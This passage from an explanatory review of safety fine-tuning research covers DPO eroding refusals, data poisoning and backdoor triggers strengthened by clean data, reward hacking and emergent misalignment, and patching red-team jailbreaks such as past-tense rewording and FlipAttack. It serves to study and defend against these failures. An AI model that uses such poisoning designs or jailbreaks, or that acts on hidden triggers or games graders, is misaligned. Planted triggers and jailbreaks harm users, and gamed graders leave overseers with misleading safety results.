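Their simplest experiment used a single prompt and one-token answers. They asked small language models whether a given statement was something they would say, after a round of supervised fine-tuning on such questions. They then ran 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the runs:

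| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Opposing answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two answers had opposite meanings, displacement was usually harmless. For example, training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 but raised the probability of other spellings of "yes".

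The theory explains why a token with the opposite meaning can become more probable. A language model turns the prompt into a hidden vector h and has an output vector W for each token. A token is more probable when its output vector points in the same direction as h. DPO moves h in the direction W(y⁺) − W(y⁻), the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's, so the tokens that gain the most probability are those whose vectors align with that difference. Subtracting two similar vectors cancels what they have in common, which for "No" and "Never" may include the negative meaning.

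For example, suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for negative meaning and one for informality. Let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, −1) and "Yes" (−1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 2). Adding it to h raises the score of "Yes" by 3 and "No" by 1, and lowers the score of "Never" by 4. Probabilities of 0.60 for "No", 0.30 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes" would become 0.45, 0.002 and 0.55. Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but the geometry is similar. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a length of 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it.

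Razin and colleagues also prove that the preferred token's probability never falls if h stays fixed and training changes only the output vectors. Their theory treats the hidden vectors as freely adjustable and describes only the immediate effect of each step, so it can't predict where a long training run will end.

### The refusal experiment

For the safety test, Razin and colleagues used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, two chat models that already refused most harmful requests. The training set was 85% (about 370) of 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Razin and colleagues always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal. When both responses had the same label, they used a reward model, which scores the quality of responses, to choose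 the preferred one. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. In one Llama preference pair, both responses declined, in slightly different words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but after training the model wrote the email.

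The learning rate may have made the damage worse. The researchers tried five rates and chose the largest one that still reduced the loss, which was 50 times the rate in the one-token experiment. A lower rate might lead to a smaller drop in refusals.

### Scoring pairs by similarity

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from their theory. Let H⁺ be the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred response, and H⁻ the same sum for the dispreferred one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

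H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺.

A higher score means the two responses in a pair are more similar, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The score tends to be high when the dispreferred response is longer, so the safety experiments used averages over tokens instead of sums. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than pairs with one of each.

They then trained on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores, and refusal rates rose. They also tried two alternatives. One was to add a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred response. The other was to replace the pairs with "gold" ones, each with a refusal and a non-refusal that humans had labelled. The table shows the average change in the log-probability of the preferred responses:

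| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59 | −48 | Falls sharply |
| All pairs, supervised term | +20 | +29 | Does not fall |
| Least similar 5% | −46 | −28 | Rises more than with the supervised term |
| Gold pairs | +55 | +25 | Does not fall |

Filtering made the models safer even though the preferred responses still became much less likely. The lost probability presumably went to other refusals. A team therefore has to judge safety by testing how often the model refuses, not by the probability of the preferred responses.

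Shorter training may account for part of the benefit of filtering. Filtering to 5% of the 370 pairs leaves about 18, which fit into a single batch of 32, so one epoch would take one training step instead of 12. The comparison did not include a random 5% of the pairs, so it cannot rule this out.

### More pairs, more steps or the wrong pairs

Likelihood displacement is a learning-curve effect only if it gets worse as a team adds pairs of the same kind. The evidence suggests that it depends mainly on the kind of pair. In a separate test on general instruction data, Razin and colleagues trained models for the same number of steps on sets of 512 pairs. The sets differed in their CHES scores. Training on high-scoring sets made the preferred responses less likely, while training on low-scoring sets made them more likely. Two simpler measures of similarity, one based on the number of edits needed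 to turn one response into the other, did not predict the outcome.

On the safety data, keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but keeping more lowered refusal rates. A team that added pairs in order of similarity would see its model get safer and then less safe. Each addition would also bring in worse pairs and more training steps, so this pattern would not by itself be evidence of a non-monotone learning curve.

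Longer training does not always make displacement more harmful. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five steps. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the three tokens whose probability had risen most in any run, and the probability of lower-case "no" had risen by 0.90. Tests at steps 5 and 25 would therefore give opposite impressions of the same run.

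There is also a theoretical reason why the number of pairs could matter. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues work out how a second pair, which prefers a⁺ to a⁻ on another prompt, affects the preferred response y⁺ on prompt x. If the two prompts have similar hidden vectors, the effect has the same sign as

[1 if y⁺ = a⁺] − [1 if y⁺ = a⁻] + π(a⁻|x) − π(a⁺|x).

If both pairs prefer "No", this quantity can't be negative, so the second pair never makes "No" less likely on the first prompt. Suppose instead that the second pair prefers "Sorry" to "Never", and the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.20 and 0.05 on the first prompt. The quantity is then 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, so the second pair makes "No" less likely. But it also makes "Sorry" more likely, which is still a refusal. This suggests that extra pairs do little harm when their preferred responses are all refusals and their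 dispreferred responses are not, although the theorem doesn't cover full sentences.

*Unintentional Unalignment* cites earlier work in which more training samples made displacement worse, but it does not plot refusal rates against the number of randomly chosen pairs. A team could make that plot by training on random sets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 pairs in which both responses are refusals, using the same number of steps for each set.

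A related problem could arise when a team collects pairs in rounds. If a model refuses 95% of the time, at least 90% of its response pairs will consist of two refusals. As the model gets safer, it produces fewer useful pairs, so a later round could undo the progress of an earlier one. This is a hypothesis, but a team can easily guard against the problem by discarding pairs in which the judge gives both responses the same label.

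### Why DPO usually improves safety

The studies that found steady improvement mostly used pairs in which one response was clearly safer than the other. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues always used one of the model's own unsafe answers as the dispreferred response, so DPO never pushed the model away from a refusal. They also trained their smaller models at a fiftieth of the learning rate used in the refusal experiment. The filtered pairs that worked so well for Guan and colleagues also contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one.

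Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, compared ways of building pairs while keeping the number fixed. They took six models of seven or eight billion parameters, gave them supervised fine-tuning, and then trained them with DPO on pairs for the same 10,000 prompts. Averaging their attack success rates over the six models gives the following results:

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Attack success |
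|---|---|---|
| Model's own best, by reward model | Model's own worst | 14% |
| Best of 11 models, by reward model | Worst of 11 models | 22% |
| Chosen by human annotators | Rejected by human annotators | 26% |
| Best of six models, by reward model | Worst of six models | 28% |
| GPT-4o's response | Model's own response | 54% |
| A larger open model's response | Model's own response | 55% |
| Human-chosen response from the dataset | Model's own response | 57% |

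All seven methods gave similar scores on general benchmarks. Wang and colleagues did not report attack success rates before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst methods made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

The paper suggests that the models in the worst groups learned to recognise style instead of safety. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps. But matching the responses for length, formatting or relevance did not solve the problem.

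Another possible explanation is how the responses were labeled. The three worst methods always label the model's own response as dispreferred, even when it is a good refusal. In the other four, a reward model or a person compared the two responses. If training against good refusals is the problem, that would also explain why Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues succeeded with preferred responses from other models, since all their dispreferred responses were unsafe.

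Wang and colleagues found the lowest attack success at moderate separability, whereas CHES filtering keeps the pairs whose responses are least similar. The two results are compatible if the responses in a good pair differ in whether they refuse but are otherwise alike. A model's own refusal and its own harmful answer to the same prompt would be such a pair.

Training on preference pairs can reduce refusals even when the two responses in each pair are clearly different, if the dataset also contains harmless prompts. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) used 20,000 pairs to train models that had already learned to refuse through supervised fine-tuning. A refusal was preferred to a harmful answer in half of the pairs, and a helpful answer to a harmless prompt was preferred to a refusal in the rest.

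| Model | Refusal of harmful prompts | Refusal of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.4% → 89.5% | 18.6% → 13.7% |
| ALLaM-7B | 92.3% → 88.1% | 16.5% → 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.8% → 86.1% | 22.6% → 17.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8% → 96.2% | 22.0% → 31.3% |

Half of the pairs directly rewarded the models for not refusing, which is enough to explain the three declines without likelihood displacement. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* that preference training on harmless pairs can weaken refusals of harmful requests. Llama-3-8B refused more after training on the same kind of data, so a team can't assume that results from one model will hold for another.

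### Changing the loss

Several researchers have tried to prevent displacement by changing the training method instead of the data. Changing only the loss is not enough. When Razin and colleagues repeated their refusal experiment with IPO, a loss that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, refusal rates still fell.

Keeping the model close to its starting point looks more promising. *Suan* (2026) reports that training Gemma-2 with DPO or its safety variant, SafeDPO, made preferred responses much less likely. The paper's method adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model and largely avoids this decline. Raising β also kept the model closer to the reference. DPO with β at 0.01 damaged safety and quality.

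*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that similar pairs contain useful information even when they are unsuitable for a margin-based loss. Its method tries small changes to the model and favours those that make the preferred response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely. Outcome A in the invented example would fail that test because the polite refusal's probability halved.

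Preventing every fall in the preferred response's probability may be too strict. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) argues that some decline is part of learning complex preferences. Preferred responses often start out among the model's most likely ones, so a model that learns to spread its probability over many good responses has to make them less likely. This decline is harmless for safety if the probability moves to other refusals, as it seems to have done after CHES filtering.

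## Can adding clean examples strengthen a bad behaviour in the data?

Adding clean examples can strengthen a bad behaviour if the contrast with the bad examples helps the model learn which feature of the prompt goes with the behaviour. In some experiments, a model learned almost nothing from a set of bad examples alone, but learned the behaviour well once harmless examples of the same kind were mixed in. The model then misbehaves only when the prompt contains that feature, so ordinary tests miss the change.

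### German replies from lists of numbers

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) named the effect after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. In their main experiment, they instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the training data contained no German. Earlier work had shown that such data can still pass a trait from one copy of a model to another, which is called subliminal learning.

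They fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these "poisoned" lists and then asked it everyday questions. It never answered in German, even when the question came from Michael. They then kept the 5,000 lists and added clean ones, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 clean lists added, the fine-tuned model answered 72.0% of Michael's questions in German and none of the other users' questions. The name had become a trigger, meaning a feature of the prompt that the behaviour depends on.

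They also varied the mixture while keeping the total at 30,000 lists. The rate of German replies was 0% when every list was clean, 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and 0% when all were poisoned. The rise and fall is more certain than the exact peak. A second set of runs with newly generated data averaged 36.7% with 30% of the lists poisoned and peaked at 46.0% with 35% poisoned.

Longer training does not explain the rise. The largest mixture took 8,210 steps, and training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for that many steps still produced no German. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4.0% German. The researchers did not run these checks for the mixtures between the two ends of the curve.

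The trigger is essential. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example in nine versions of the experiment, the rate dropped to zero in all nine, including some where it had exceeded 90%. The clean data also has to resemble the poisoned data. When they replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the model gave no German replies. When they replaced half of them, the rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the answers.

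Too much clean data can weaken the effect again if there are few poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 200,000 clean lists, only about one in three training batches of 128 contained a poisoned list. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the effect persisted even with 400,000 clean ones.

### Misaligned answers and misread digits

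Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with reward hacking, a behaviour that matters more for safety, in which a model satisfies a grading rule without doing the task well. For instance, the model would just list keywords when asked to define a term and told that the score depended on the share of technical keywords. Each reward-hacking example came with an inoculation prompt, an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to show it without the instruction. The clean examples were the original model's answers to similar tasks, with a normal assistant prompt.

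Every training set had 970 examples, and every run took the same number of steps. After training on reward hacking alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions asked under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. Replacing 776 of the reward-hacking examples with clean ones, which left 20% reward hacking, raised the rate to 15.7%. In one answer, the model advised a user to wait after a child might have swallowed a button battery. Under the normal assistant prompt, the rate stayed at 4.5%.

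These figures come from the epoch with the most misaligned answers, which inflates them slightly. A model trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by the same method, much less than the increase to 15.7%. Using general instructions as the clean data also had an effect here, but a weaker one, producing 9.7%. Maths problems produced 6.0%.

Adding clean data can fix one error and worsen another, as it did in an experiment with a small image classifier. The fine-tuning data contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with an added white patch and the label 7, and 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. After fine-tuning, the classifier misread 83.5% of ordinary 0s to 4s as 7, but only 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with a patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled 0s to 4s without the patch removed the first error but raised the second to 60.5%. Adding more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered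 the second error to 6.2%.

The table compares these results with another experiment, in which the poisoned examples were 600 obsolete bird names and the trait was answering like someone from the 19th century. The last column gives results after training on the mixture, for prompts without the trigger.

| Behaviour | Bad data only | With clean data | No trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| German replies | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
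| 19th-century answers | 8.1% | 71.9% | Up to 6.1% |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | Up to 0.3% |

The judge for the 19th-century answers was lenient. The researchers checked 220 answers that it had counted as 19th-century, from runs with another model, and found a coherent 19th-century persona in only 55.5% of them.

### An explanation from ridge regression

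Every poisoned list involves both the number task and the name Michael, so the poisoned data doesn't show which of them goes with German. Clarke and colleagues model this as a ridge regression that predicts how strongly a response shows the trait, using one feature for the task and one for the trigger. A poisoned example has both features, a clean example has only the task, and an everyday question from Michael has only the trigger. The ridge penalty keeps the weights small.

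Let t and s be the sizes of the task and trigger features, λ the penalty, p the number of poisoned examples and m the number of clean ones. Let q measure how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. On an everyday question from Michael, the model is expected to show a fraction

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·m))

of the trait, where a = λ/t² and c = λ/s².

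Suppose the task feature has size 3, the trigger has size 1, the penalty is 10, and there are 10 poisoned examples. Then a is 10/9 and c is 10. With no clean examples, L is 1/(1 + 1 + 9), or 0.09. The task gets most of the credit because a larger feature needs a smaller weight to produce the same response, and the penalty is on the weights. Here the task is three times as large as the trigger, so it accounts for nine times as much of the trait. Clean examples of the same task change the division:

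| Clean examples | Task's share of the trait | Trigger's share of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 |

Without clean examples, the regression reproduces 0.91 of the trait on the poisoned examples. Almost none of this carries over to everyday questions, which do not involve the task. In clean examples, the task occurs without the trait, so the regression has to use the trigger to fit the poisoned examples. The trigger's share stops at 0.5 because 10 poisoned examples are too few to outweigh the penalty.

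The formula also reproduces other results. In this case, adding only poisoned examples never raises L above 0.10, and adding unrelated data leaves it at 0.09. With a fixed total of 20 examples, L is zero if all are clean, 0.34 if half are poisoned and about 0.10 if all are poisoned, so it is highest for a mix of clean and poisoned examples.

Activations measured in two of the German-trained models are consistent with this account. Training on poisoned lists alone shifted the activations slightly towards German for every user, although the model still answered in English. Training on the mixture shifted them about six times as far for Michael and hardly at all for anyone else.

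Some results do not fit the regression. Another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, began to answer Michael in German after training on 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean ones. It never did so when the researchers used plain gradient descent instead of their usual optimizer (the rule for updating the weights). In a separate experiment with lists from a misaligned model, training on 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists produced 70% misaligned answers, while training on 150,000 of each produced 26%. The formula predicts the opposite order. Clarke and colleagues therefore present the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

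### When the number of bad examples matters most

In other experiments, adding clean data makes little difference. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted training documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents, but 250 were enough to make the trigger produce gibberish in every model, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

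They found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the trigger worked. Based on the curve they fitted, with 20 poisoned examples the trigger would work 61% of the time in a dataset of 1,000 and 49% in a dataset of 100,000. With 50 poisoned examples, the difference almost disappears.

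The design of these experiments probably explains why their results differ from those of the German one. For each poisoned example, Souly and colleagues included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, so the model had the contrast it needed at every dataset size. Most of the added data was harmless instructions. The poisoned examples also showed the bad behaviour openly, whereas the number lists contained no German.

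Both results can follow from the ridge formula. With plenty of matching clean data, L is close to 1/(1 + c/p), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. In the worked case, increasing the clean examples from 100 to an unlimited number raises L only from 0.48 to 0.50, while increasing the poisoned examples from 10 to 100 raises the limit from 0.50 to 0.91. Clean data should therefore strengthen a behaviour when the bad examples are too weak to teach it alone and no other data separates the trigger from the task. When other data already separates them, the number of bad examples should matter more.

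If the bad data can cause the behaviour on its own, adding clean data usually reduces the behaviour, but it can still appear when the prompt contains a trigger. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. Training on insecure code alone is known to cause misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. With mixtures of up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python strings, 25.0% were misaligned with the 90% mixture and 22.3% with a mixture containing only 20% insecure code.

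Averaged over all eight questions, misalignment under the coding prompt fell as the share of clean data rose, but some questions did not follow this trend. When the researchers offered the model one wish, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate mixture of clean and bad data, and the difference was too large to be chance across six seeds. Replacing bad examples with good ones can therefore make the model worse on a particular question even when the average improves.

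The order of training also matters, because clean data can weaken a bad behaviour when it comes after the bad data, even if it might strengthen that behaviour in a mixture. Souly and colleagues found that continued fine-tuning on clean data eventually reduced the success of their backdoor to nearly zero. After Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations, only 0.41% of its answers under the coding prompt were misaligned.

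### Safety examples that share a format

The same mechanism could limit good behaviour to one kind of prompt. If all of a team's safety examples share a distinctive format, like the vendor's short, blunt questions in the earlier example, the model might learn to refuse harmful requests only in that format. This is an inference from the experiments above, none of which tested it on safety data.

The closest test is a defence against harmful fine-tuning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and 11 safety examples, with a prefix of 150 random tokens before each safety example. The attack success rate was 3.64% with the prefix in the test prompt and 26.18% without it, so refusal depended partly on the prefix. A standard system prompt also worked in place of the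 random tokens, with an attack success rate of 7.64%.

However, the marked examples concentrated the benefit on prompts with the prefix without making the model less safe on other prompts. On prompts without the prefix, the model's attack success rate was 26.18%, compared with 34.91% for a model trained on the same 11 safety examples without the prefix. The contrast in this experiment was also unusually strong, because the 100 unmarked examples showed the model complying with harmful requests.

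Real training data can create conditions like this by accident. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. About 250 training examples taught it to reject false claims phrased like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" It also learned to reject true claims in that format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing those training examples, or adding true claims in the same format with correct answers, reduced this error. Every version of the model still rejected over 90% of the false claims.

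Studies of refusals offer related evidence. *Safety Mirage* (2025) reports that safety-tuned models that take both images and text can refuse or comply based on a question's wording rather than whether it is harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) found that training a model on harmless examples it had at first refused weakened its safety only when no narrow, surface-level shortcut could account for them. That fits the idea that a telltale format can limit how far a learned behaviour generalises, whether good or bad.

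The ridge model suggests when a shared format would be dangerous. In the vendor's safety examples, harmfulness and the format always occur together. A chat model that already recognises harmful requests probably represents harmfulness much more strongly than the format. If the ratio is three to one, as in the worked case, harmfulness gets 0.82 of the credit for refusing and the format gets 0.09, so most refusals carry over to other formats. Ordinary conversations don't change this split because they have neither feature.

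Teams often reduce over-refusal by adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. These could change it if they come in a different format, because they would then have the same role as the clean number lists. In the worst case, where the model cannot distinguish them from harmful requests, the second table applies, with harmfulness in place of the task and the format in place of the trigger. Adding 10 of these requests to 10 safety examples would then cut the strength of refusal outside the vendor's format from 0.82 to 0.31, and adding 100 would cut it to 0.05. A capable model can distinguish most of them, so the real effect should be much smaller.

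A team could test this by training two models on the same safety examples for the same number of steps, adding harmless look-alikes in the vendor's format to one dataset and as long messages from ordinary users to the other. It would then measure attack success on harmful requests in both formats. If the inference is right, the long look-alikes should make the model answer more harmful requests in long messages, while look-alikes in the vendor's format should not.

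## What happens when a red-team failure is patched with a few examples?

Training on a single refusal example can restore most of the refusals a model lost in later fine-tuning. A failure that the model's original safety training never covered is harder to patch. The patch may miss close variants of the failure or make the model refuse harmless requests.

Developers often find failures through red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes a "break-fix" cycle for Microsoft's Phi-3 models that repeats data collection, DPO, benchmarking and red teaming. A small patch follows the same cycle. Testers find a failure, writers produce a few corrected responses, and the team fine-tunes the model on them and repeats the test.

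Suppose a model refuses to write a phishing email but writes one when asked for it as part of a screenplay. The team fine-tunes the model on 20 requests for phishing screenplays, each paired with a refusal. If the model now refuses those requests but still puts a working scam into a short story, the fix is narrow. If it refuses harmful instructions in any kind of fiction, the fix is broad. If it also refuses to write a harmless scene about a bank clerk, the team has overcorrected. If it becomes more likely to write phishing emails under another pretext, such as staff training, the failure has moved to that pretext. Several of these outcomes can occur at once, and repeating the original test won't show which ones did.

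### Restoring refusals with one example

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, which removed nearly all their refusals. They then trained each model for ten epochs on one example, a refusal to explain how to bypass system security checks. The table shows attack success rates on 330 harmful requests:

| Model | Original | After 100 harmful examples | After one refusal |
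|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

One refusal worked about as well after training on 1,000 harmful examples. It also worked when the harmful training data included the same question about security checks with a harmful answer.

In Llama-2-7B-Chat, one refusal example cut the attack success rate from 95.2% to between 0.0% and 16.4%, depending on the example's topic. Refusals of vague requests, such as "How can I cause damage?", worked best, and a refusal about malware worked worst.

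Adding more safety examples did little to improve safety and noticeably lowered accuracy at writing database queries, the task the models had just learned. Each run lasted ten epochs, so the larger sets probably also meant more training steps, which may have caused some of the drop in accuracy.

### Why one example can be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by the structure of the safety gradient, the direction in which the weights must change to make the refusal more likely. For each weight matrix, the gradient is a matrix G of the same size, which can be written as a sum

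G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u and v is a unit vector, and the singular value σ is the size of its term. The first k terms hold a share (σ₁² + … + σₖ²)/(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) of the gradient's energy. For example, if the only singular values are 3 and 1, the first term holds 90%. In the four models the researchers measured, the top 20 terms out of thousands held between 86% and 95%.

They also report that the main directions are nearly opposite to those of harmful training, and that different refusals share most of their directions. On this account, harmful fine-tuning pushes the weights along a few directions, and almost any general refusal pushes them back. To test this, they edited damaged models directly, using only the top terms of the gradient, and found that 20 to 50 terms were enough to restore refusals to about their original level.

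The edit is better evidence than the low rank itself, because any short example produces a gradient of limited rank, whether or not it concerns safety. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of one rank-one term per token. Zhang and colleagues also prove, under assumptions about the shape of the loss, that the number of training steps needed depends on the number of important directions, not the number of weights. But the proof covers only how fast the model learns its one training response, so it doesn't explain why the refusal carries over to 330 other requests.

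The most likely reason is that the models had already learned to refuse those requests. The patched Mistral model still answered 16.4% of them, compared with 23.6% for the original, so the one example mostly restored old refusals and added few new ones. The method for choosing the example also relied on the earlier training. It searched 256 candidates for the one that would bring the damaged model's responses to harmful requests closest to the original model's without hurting the new task. A team patching a new failure has no original model that already handles it safely to use as a target.

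It is also unclear whether the one-example patch overcorrects. The tests covered general knowledge, conversation and the new tasks, but included no over-refusal benchmark, so a model that refused every risky-looking request could have scored just as well. The only sign of over-refusal comes from the direct edits, where overly strong edits made models reject harmless requests and fail at their tasks.

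### Patching a failure that training never covered

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) studied a failure of this second kind in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* GPT-3.5 Turbo refused all 100 direct harmful requests. When they asked how people *used to* do the same things, with up to 20 rewordings per request, the model answered 74% of the requests, so the original safety training had been a narrow fix.

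To patch the failure, they fine-tuned the model on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, all with the same one-sentence refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept these refusals fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the mixture. The table gives approximate numbers of conversations, worked out from the percentages they report:

| Ordinary conversations | Refusals in mixture | Past-tense attack success | Over-refusal |
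|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 74% | 3% |
| 19,300 | 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 7,500 | 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 3,500 | 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 900 | 30% | 0% | 61% |

The patch worked on new requests, so the model had not just memorised the 50 requests it was trained on. But over-refusal ranged from 6% to 61% with the same 394 refusals, depending on what the team mixed with them. The harmless test requests matched the harmful ones in topic but not in tense, so the test can't show whether the model also began to refuse harmless questions about history. That might happen if the past tense became a cue for refusing.

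In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) started from far fewer observed failures, with one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. They had a language model write 1,000 variants per strategy, keeping the style but changing the harmful goal. They then fine-tuned a separate classifier on the variants and on harmless prompts, and used it to screen prompts before they reached the main model. This cut attack success by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on altered versions, such as attacks that hid requests in Morse code instead of the Caesar cipher or ASCII codes used in the training attacks.

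A patch made of text-matching rules also did well on attacks of the same kind, but it lost much more of its effect on the altered ones. The classifier improved substantially when the researchers generated more variants or used a more capable model to write them. Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold so that it blocked no more harmless prompts than before, but those prompts were ordinary user queries, so the result is little evidence of how it treats harmless requests that look risky. Every test attack was also a version of a strategy that the patch had covered, so the study doesn't show how well the patch works against entirely new strategies.

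### Whether a fix spreads to other attacks

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested patches against attacks the patches had not covered, though they used many more than a few examples. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. The researchers looked for experts that were more active when a jailbreak succeeded than when the model refused the same request stated plainly. They trained those experts to refuse, then adjusted the routing so that jailbreaks took much the same path as plain requests.

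The table shows how often OLMoE, a small open model, responded safely to three jailbreaks. FlipAttack scrambles the text, DeepInception hides the request inside a story, and Persuasion rewrites it as a persuasive appeal. The last row shows the results for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

| Patch | FlipAttack | DeepInception | Persuasion | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
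| FlipAttack | 100% | 18% | 20% | 12% |
| DeepInception | 38% | 100% | 16% | 12% |
| Persuasion | 39% | 58% | 100% | 24% |
| All three | 100% | 100% | 98% | 24% |
| FlipAttack, all weights | 99% | 100% | 98% | 72% |

Most of the single-attack patches protected mainly against the attack they were trained on. Fine-tuning all the weights on the FlipAttack data also protected against other attacks, but over-refusal reached 72% and the model's score on a maths benchmark fell from 62% to 19%. Someone who retested only FlipAttack would have seen almost no difference between this patch and the narrower one trained on the same data.

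When models patched against one attack were tested on a different one, they became slightly less safe in four of six cases. The drops were at most nine points on 100 test requests, so they could be due to chance rather than a sign that the failure had moved. On a second set of harmful requests, the DeepInception patch raised safe responses to FlipAttack from 22% to 44%. Patching against all three attacks worked better than patching against one, but in a larger model, Qwen3-30B, the combined patch raised over-refusal from 5% to 24%, while single-attack patches raised it to between 9% and 16%.

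A patch can also hide a failure without removing it. When Liang and colleagues forced the fully fine-tuned OLMoE models to process jailbreaks with the original model's routing, the share of safe responses to FlipAttack fell from 99% to 61%. Fine-tuning had worked partly by sending these prompts to different experts. With the selective patch, the share fell only from 100% to 94% in the same test. An attack designed to avoid the repaired experts succeeded 60% of the time against full fine-tuning and 12% against the selective patch.

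### Repeating the loop

Adversarial training automates the patching loop, so it shows what happens over many rounds. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) applied it to language models that classify text, for example as spam or not spam. In each round, they searched for strings of tokens that could be added to the end of a text to make the current model misclassify it. They then added 200 attacked texts to a growing pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data.

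On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on clean text usually held steady or improved. In these curves, more corrected examples did not appear to make the models worse. Larger models kept most of their protection when the researchers inserted the string nine-tenths of the way through the text, but no model was reliably protected when the string was at the beginning.

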